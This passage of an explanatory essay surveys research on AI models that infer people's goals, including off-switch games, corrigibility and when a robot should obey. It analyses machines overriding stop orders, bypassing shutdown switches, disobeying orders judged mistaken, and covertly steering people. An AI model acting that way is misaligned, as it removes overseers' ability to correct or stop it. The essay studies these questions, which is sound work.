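| | Person has a true belief | Person has a false belief | Person's belief has been updated | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.8 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 48.0 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 34.0 |
| LAIP with GPT-4 | 78.4 | 46.6 | 80.4 | 67.5 |

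LAIP barely improved on GPT-4 when the person had a false belief, which is when an assistant's help would be most useful. It also generates its list of hypotheses before any actions are observed, though Gelpí and colleagues suggest revising the list as evidence arrives.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) revises the structure of the model instead. The system adds another kind of mental state, such as a belief, if the resulting gain in certainty about its answer exceeds a fixed penalty. The penalty discourages needless additions, but certainty is a poor guide to when an addition is needed. As Maya climbed the stairs, the assistant was 99.6 per cent sure she was heading for the front door. Its certainty was already so high that it would have had little to gain by adding anything.

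### Training a model to propose goals

Calling a large language model for every hypothesis is slow. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, instead train a small language model to write down several hypotheses and their probabilities in one go. The training needs no record of what people really wanted. If the model lists hypotheses m with probabilities q, its reward is

$$R=\sum_i q_i\log\big[P(\text{actions}\mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big]-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$$

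A planner or a larger language model supplies the probability of the actions, and the last term rewards the model for spreading its probabilities. For any list, R is highest when the q's follow Bayes' rule, and its value is then the logarithm of the sum of prior times likelihood. The model can raise R further only by improving the list. In the example of the new goal with a prior of 0.01, adding that goal raises R by 0.17 after one action and 1.45 after two.

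The prior also discourages goals so broad that they fit almost any action. In the household tests, a goal is a set of objects to put somewhere, such as plates on the table. If the model lists every object in the flat as part of the goal, anything the person picks up looks like progress. A larger language model therefore rates how sensible each goal is, and gives a low prior to one that puts an apple in the dishwasher.

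The researchers measured how much faster a simulated person finished household tasks when a helper acted on the inferred goals. With a trained model of 4 billion parameters, the speedup was 19.1 per cent. It fell to 17.0 per cent without the prior, 10.3 per cent with only one hypothesis, and 5.2 per cent without the term that rewards spreading probability. Committing too early to one goal therefore reduced the speedup more than padding the goals did.

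Before training, the same model gave a speedup of only 2.3 per cent, while Google's much larger Gemini 3 Flash gave 17.7 per cent. When 12 students controlled the person themselves, the speedup was 19.7 per cent with the trained model, 2.6 per cent with the untrained one and 23.4 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. The difference between the trained model and Gemini was not significant, and larger models have improved since.

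In a simpler test, where someone moved two coloured blocks together on a grid, the trained models gave speedups of 23 to 25 per cent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave none, because their guesses kept changing and the helper kept turning round. That comparison is less fair, since only the trained models' prompt included the information that the person always fetched the nearer block first.

### When the goal changes midway

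These tests show little about people who change their minds about what they want. The diner in LAIP's test changed destination but not preferences, and the "updated belief" questions are about changes in belief. MindZero's household prompt specified that the person would keep to one task throughout. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) leaves changes of goal to future work.

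Suppose Maya takes ten steps towards the kitchen and then starts climbing the stairs, and each step has a probability of 0.9 under the goal it serves and 0.05 under the other. The assistant invents the goal "upstairs", with a prior of 0.01. If it assumes that she wanted to go upstairs all along, the new goal must also account for the ten steps towards the kitchen, and it takes 12 steps up the stairs to become more probable than the kitchen. If she may have changed her mind, the new goal has to account only for the steps since then, but the change also has a prior probability. *Agents and Devices* (2018) sets this at 1/(t + 1) after t steps, or 1/11 here. The new goal then becomes more probable than the kitchen after three steps up.

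An assistant also has to decide when to look for new goals. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* describes a method that tries new goals when a few of its guesses hold most of the probability. If the method had only two goals and going upstairs were equally improbable under both, their probabilities would stay even and it would not look for a new goal, although both were wrong. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that doesn't wait for such a signal, because it keeps proposing new goals from the context and from the guesses that currently look likely.

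*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that uses a person's speech as well as their actions. The robot keeps a one-sentence summary of both, and a language model uses it to update the possible goals. In a kitchen, the summary names the likely dish, so an early wrong guess could influence later ones.

### A routine instead of a goal

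Maya may have a routine of checking the post at eleven and then making coffee, rather than a new goal every time she leaves her study. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents such routines as short computer programs. In its method, ROTE, a language model writes many Python programs that could have produced the observed actions. Each program predicts one action at a time, with a small probability of error to allow for other actions. ROTE gives shorter programs higher priors, updates each program's probability by Bayes' rule, and can replace unlikely programs with new ones.

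A program can also be made to fit the last action by adding a line for it, such as one that makes Maya turn right on this particular morning. The preference for short programs limits this. Under the usual simplicity prior, adding a line of ten binary digits makes the program about a thousand times less probable. With a 5 per cent chance of error, correctly predicting one odd turn makes the program only 19 times more probable. Correctly predicting three makes it 6,859 times more probable, so if an exception recurs, the benefit of adding a rule for it soon outweighs the penalty for length.

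Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on a grid where simulated agents followed ten scripts, such as patrolling in a circle. ROTE predicted the agents' moves better than three other methods, and not significantly worse than people did. It also matched people at predicting human players, but the researchers had asked those players to act out the same ten scripts, so their behavior was more regular than most people's. People were better than ROTE at predicting goal-directed scripts, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

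Once ROTE has written a program, it can run it many steps ahead with almost no extra computation, and the programs carried over to new layouts better than the other methods' predictions did. A program can also capture habits that a list of goals leaves out. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) notes that an assistant that considers all goals equally likely can't use the time of day to predict that someone will want coffee at eight o'clock, or predict that they will want cream and sugar before they add them.

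But the same work objects that predicting actions directly discards the intentions behind them. If a ladder blocks the corridor, an assistant that knows Maya wants coffee can predict that she will go round through the garden. A program that only outputs "turn left" gives the assistant no useful prediction here, and doesn't tell it what to bring if the coffee has run out. Jha and colleagues predicted only actions. They suggest that a program's internal states could serve as beliefs, but have not tested whether people see them that way. Even a program that reproduces everything Maya does only describes her policy, which by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is compatible with any reward function.

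## What should an assistant do when a person's action contradicts its model?

An assistant often has to act before it has found a better model of the person. Suppose it is about to grind coffee beans for Maya, expecting her to be pleased, and she says "stop". It can comply, ask her why, do something more cautious, or carry on. Complying does not always help, because a request may be based on a false belief, as when the programmer asked to reinstall a package that was already there.

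Suppose grinding the beans is worth 1 to Maya if her father is awake and −4 if he is asleep, because the noise would wake him. Asking her subtracts 0.3 for the interruption, and she always answers correctly. The cautious option, filling the grinder without starting it, is worth 0.4 if her father is awake and −0.1 if he is asleep, because the assistant then has to empty it again.

| Probability that grinding is a mistake | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
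|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | **0.90** | −1.50 | −2.50 | −3.50 |
| Ask | 0.68 | **0.20** | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Fill the grinder and wait | 0.39 | 0.15 | **0.05** | −0.05 |
| Comply | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.00** |

Carrying on is best when the probability that the assistant's plan is a mistake is below 0.075, asking is best between 0.075 and 0.8, and complying is best above 0.8. Other values in the example would move these limits, but the assistant would still need to know how likely a mistake is and how much it would matter to Maya.

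### What an order to stop reveals

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine should let a person switch it off. The game is a simple *assistance game*, a model in which a person and a machine share the person's reward function but only the person knows it. The machine moves first and can carry out its plan, propose the plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off, and switching it off gives a reward of 0.

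Let U be the plan's value to the person and π(U) the probability that she lets it go ahead. The machine's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Suppose the assistant thinks grinding is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −4 with probability 0.1. Going ahead is worth 0.5 on average. If Maya always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.9, because she stops the plan only if it is bad, so Δ is 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine thinks its plan could be either good or bad.

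People make mistakes, so suppose that Maya gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time. Her order to stop then raises the probability that grinding is a mistake from 0.1 to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=0.5$$

Going ahead would now be worth −1.5, so the assistant should stop. It should stop whenever the probability of a mistake is above 0.2. Maya's order to stop raises the probability above 0.2 if her error rate is below 4/13, or about 31 per cent. If her error rate is higher than that, her order is such weak evidence that a machine maximising expected value would override it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other beliefs and patterns of error. Whether the machine should defer depends on how confident it is in its own decision and in the person's.

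The kind of error matters as well as the rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake, using the Boltzmann rule (their β is the reciprocal of the one used here). At β = 1, Maya would wrongly stop a good plan 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only 2 per cent. Waiting is then worth 0.65, still more than going ahead. In this example the assistant should wait as long as β is above about 0.47, the value at which she would stop 38 per cent of good plans.

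Maya's order is evidence only if it depends on the plan's value. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth half as much as going ahead. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

Now suppose the assistant's model leaves out other people's sleep, so it gives the bad case a probability of zero. The assistant then treats every order to stop as one of Maya's errors, and no order can change that probability. A designer can't fix this by making the assistant as uncertain as possible. In simulations, an assistant was most useful when its stated uncertainty matched what its evidence justified, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

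### An error in the machine's own goals

People want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong, which may include the machine's beliefs about what they value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes such a case. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.) A risky plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10 per cent of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine treats the risky plan as worth either 2 or 54.

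The faulty machine prefers the risky plan whichever value is right, so the person's orders can't change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases the plan loses 50, which takes 2.5 off the game's average value. The other cases can earn at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it.

Carey then hard-coded the machine to shut down when told to. The person can now order the safe alternative first, and order a shutdown if the machine ignores this. That earns 1 if the machine works and 0 if it is faulty, an average of 0.9. But the protection fails if the machine can avoid the situation in which the switch works. A large reward for shutting down makes a working machine shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what it would have earned by continuing makes it nearly indifferent, so a trivial benefit from bypassing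 the switch is enough to change its behaviour.

Carey accepts the off-switch theorem but points out that it requires the machine to draw correct conclusions from its evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, and they propose representing its uncertainty accurately. Carey replies that the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally intractable. He recommends shutdown mechanisms that depend on less, such as one small piece of verified code.

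Carey's argument is stronger for emergencies. The off-switch game shows when it is sensible for an assistant to defer, but if the assistant stops only when stopping is best according to its model, there is no protection against a fault in that model.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised another objection, which he called the problem of *fully updated deference*. If a machine defers only because it is uncertain, it will stop deferring once it has learned all it can about what people want.

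In the coffee example, suppose the assistant watches Maya for months and lowers the probability that grinding is a mistake from 0.1 to 0.01. She still gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time. Her order to stop therefore raises the probability only to 0.08, below the limit of 0.2, so the assistant grinds the beans anyway. The same order stopped the assistant when it knew less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the incentive to wait shrinks to zero as uncertainty disappears. They also concede that a machine with other sources of information might disable its switch, consult those sources and decide for itself.

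The machine would be right to override her if its model were correct, because her order would then be a mistake eleven times out of twelve. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this kind of behaviour is desirable or a defect. But a machine can become confident in the wrong goal if the right one is missing from the set it considers. The assistant that watched Maya climb the stairs assigned a 99.6 per cent probability to her wanting the front door, and more evidence of the same kind would have raised that figure.

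Designers could instead make deference independent of uncertainty. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests experimenting with mechanisms other than uncertainty about reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising a single reward function cannot meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction across a class of problems where it can switch itself off or tamper with its reward. It proposes separate objectives in strict order of priority, so that the agent pursues its task only through actions the safety objectives have not ruled out. Designers would still have to specify those objectives correctly, but they may be easier to check than a complete model of what Maya wants.

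### Following orders or following preferences

An assistant that always obeys will carry out the person's mistaken orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that treats each order as evidence of what the person wants and then acts on its estimate.

If its model is right, a robot that infers what the person wants does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward given every order so far, and obeying the latest order is always an option. Milli and colleagues proved that blind obedience is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. The inferring robot's advantage comes from disobeying, so it obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. When people are more erratic, this advantage is eventually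 larger, but the robot learns more slowly because their orders are noisier.

Missing features can reverse this result. Suppose Maya orders coffee on 16 mornings out of 20 and tea on the other four, and coffee is normally worth 1 more to her. If the tea orders are slips of the tongue, an assistant that brings coffee anyway leaves her 1 better off on each of those four mornings. But she may order tea when her father is asleep because the grinder would wake him, which would lower coffee's value to her by 3. Tea is then worth 2 more than coffee, and an assistant that brings coffee leaves her 2 worse off each time. An assistant with no feature for noise will mistake these orders for slips.

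Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with ten actions, ten features and β = 0.5. (They write β = 2 in their papers because they divide by β.) Robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually did as well as possible. A designer who is unsure what matters to someone should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

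### Obeying the first ten orders

Milli and colleagues also designed a test for missing features, using a robot that has no prior and adopts whichever reward function makes the person's orders most probable. This robot will obey its first order as long as some reward function would make the ordered action the best one available, even if its value of β is wrong.

If no reward function in the assistant's model can explain a person's order, the model may be missing something. Suppose a thermostat has three settings, and the assistant thinks Maya's comfort depends only on a weight multiplied by the temperature. The highest setting is best if the weight is positive, and the lowest is best if it is negative. If she asks for the middle setting, no weight makes it the best of the three, so the model must be missing something.

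The robot obeys every order for the first ten rounds. Meanwhile, it treats each order as if it were the first, finds the reward function that best explains it, and checks whether it would have chosen the action it was ordered to take. If nearly all the actions match, the robot starts acting on its own estimates. Otherwise it keeps obeying. In simulations with missing features, robots that used the test earned more than those that didn't, and the test did no harm when the features were complete.

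An assistant can decide whether to obey an order separately from deciding whether to learn from it. It can obey without drawing any conclusion from the order, much as Bobu and colleagues' robot learned little from pushes it could not explain.

The test finds large gaps more easily than small ones. When ten actions are described by nine random features, each action is the best under some set of weights. A robot that lacked just one of the ten features in these simulations would therefore pass the test every time. It would also pass in Maya's house if her father was away for the first ten orders. This fits Carey's general warning that a system protected against some errors in its model will still resist correction when it has others.

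### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking can reveal a reason that no order or action would. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* presents a method called BALI, in which a robot helping a cook decides when to ask a question and which one to ask. The stated principle is to ask when the expected information outweighs the interruption. In practice, the robot compares its current uncertainty with the cost of interrupting:

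$$-\sum_{g}p(g)\log p(g)\;>\;C(t)\,\log n$$

The left side is the *entropy* of the robot's beliefs about the goal g, which is highest when all n goals are equally likely. C(t) is the cost, which is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. If two goals have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 47 per cent of its maximum, so the robot asks if C(t) is below 0.47.

To choose a question, the assistant estimates how uncertain it would be after each possible answer and picks the question that reduces uncertainty most on average. For example, if the cook may be making oatmeal or a parfait, it is useful to ask, "Should the dish be warm or chilled?"

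The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking sessions in which the robot had no list of recipes. Without asking questions, it averaged 4.9 mistakes per session. When it asked questions, about two per session, it averaged 4.1 mistakes with a small language model and 3.1 with a larger one. Its best guess was right 57.5 per cent of the time without questions and 75.2 or 78.9 per cent with them. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their goals, and the three trials with real people are too few to show whether the questions annoyed them.

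BALI's rule for asking also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. At a 0.1 probability that grinding is a mistake, asking Maya is worth 0.6 and carrying on is worth 0.5, so the assistant should ask. If the penalty for waking her father were 0.5 instead of 4, carrying on would be worth 0.85 and the assistant should not ask, even though the entropy would be the same.

### Arranging for people to reveal their goals

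A robot can also learn more by changing the situation. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* describes a robot that steers people towards *critical decision points*, where their next action would depend on their goal. If a cook could be making either salad or stew, the robot fetches the ingredients that both need. The cook then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which shows the robot which dish they are making.

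The robot plans several moves ahead and favours actions that suit many recipes and lead the person to make revealing choices. Fetching a spoon is both cautious and informative, since the spoon will probably be useful even if the robot's guess is wrong. In simulations of 30 recipes that took 18.7 steps on average, this robot and its partner needed 0.70 extra steps. A robot that chose the most informative action at each step needed 7.02, and one that only updated its beliefs from its observations needed 11.0. As with BALI, the simulated people made no mistakes and kept to one goal. The researchers also tried the method on a real robot in two case studies, with a member of the research team as the cook.

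The method works partly by taking options away from the person. Neither partner could wait or repeat an action, so the person had to take a more specific step once the robot had used up the steps common to many recipes. In a real kitchen, someone who hasn't decided what to cook might make stew because the robot has already put everything beside the pan, and the robot would count this as evidence that they had wanted stew all along.

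This approach also works on people who want to hide their goals. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot showed itself to make its opponent flee towards a revealing spot, then moved out of sight to watch which way they went next. With a researcher controlling the opponent, the robot caught them in 27 steps on average, 24 fewer than a robot that simply tried to get close. The research's discussion of limitations does not cover whether people would object to being steered. Maya can decline to answer a question, but she may not notice that her assistant has arranged the kitchen to test her.

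### When no move can correct the robot

A robot that reads actions too literally can leave a person with no way to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants one of two shapes, and each player has one block left:

- Shape A needs both blocks at the side.
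- Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top.

Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for A. If the person puts a block at the side, a literal robot gives that action a probability of 1 under A and 0.5 under B, so its probability for A rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375), or 0.4. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side and again completes B. The robot completes B in both cases whenever its prior for A is below one-third, however rational it assumes the person to be.

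Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes the person is choosing a signal. Someone who wanted B would do slightly better by starting on top, because a block at the side might lead a slightly unreliable robot to add another there. The robot therefore takes a block at the side as a signal for A. As the person's assumed rationality increases, the probability the robot assigns to A approaches 1 from any prior above zero. By the paper's formulas, with a prior of 0.25, β = 3 for the person and β = 1 for the unreliable robot they imagine, that probability reaches 0.67, which is enough.

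The proof assumes that the person is almost perfectly rational and knows the robot's starting beliefs, that each goal has its own signal, and that signalling doesn't set the task back. There were no human participants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate, but people need to know the code to have that control. Someone who wants B but doesn't know the code will start at the side half the time, and get A. If people want A a quarter of the time and none of them is signalling, this robot builds the wrong shape in 37.5 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for the literal robot. In Milli and Dragan's experiments, robots that assumed people were teaching did badly with people who weren't, which suggests that this risk is real.

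The analysis also leaves out truly unexpected actions, such as placing a block far away from the others. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac expect that a robot would typically lose confidence after seeing such an action and choose not to act.

### Which model of people makes a good assistant?

Assistance games were long limited to small problems like this one. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. One neural network predicts the goal and the person's next action, and the assistant uses those predictions to plan. The assistant learned to respond sensibly to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, then removed the remaining extra blocks after the person broke one.

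Training required a simulated person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two pursued the goal as well as they could, one roughly following the Boltzmann rule. Three imitated recordings of five real people, and the other three combined imitation with planning, using a method called piKL. The table shows four of the eight. For imitation and piKL, it shows the models trained on all the recordings.

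| Simulated person | Average surprisal of real people's actions | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planning only | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation only | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The approximately Boltzmann-rational model predicted people worst and built far faster than people did. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with all the simulated people, the assistants trained with the piKL models generally did best, even though imitation predicted individual actions more accurately.

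The researchers then tested one piKL-trained assistant with real people. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. This study did not include assistants trained with the other simulated people, so we can't tell from it how much the choice of piKL contributed.

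Some of the other assistants were too cautious. One, trained with a standard method, built almost nothing, because early in training most of its blocks were wrong and each wrong block lost it a point. Rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so it could place the blocks itself.

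The Minecraft assistant also had an advantage over Maya's because it could represent every possible goal, each of which was an arrangement of ten types of block in a small grid. No correction could therefore involve something missing from its model.
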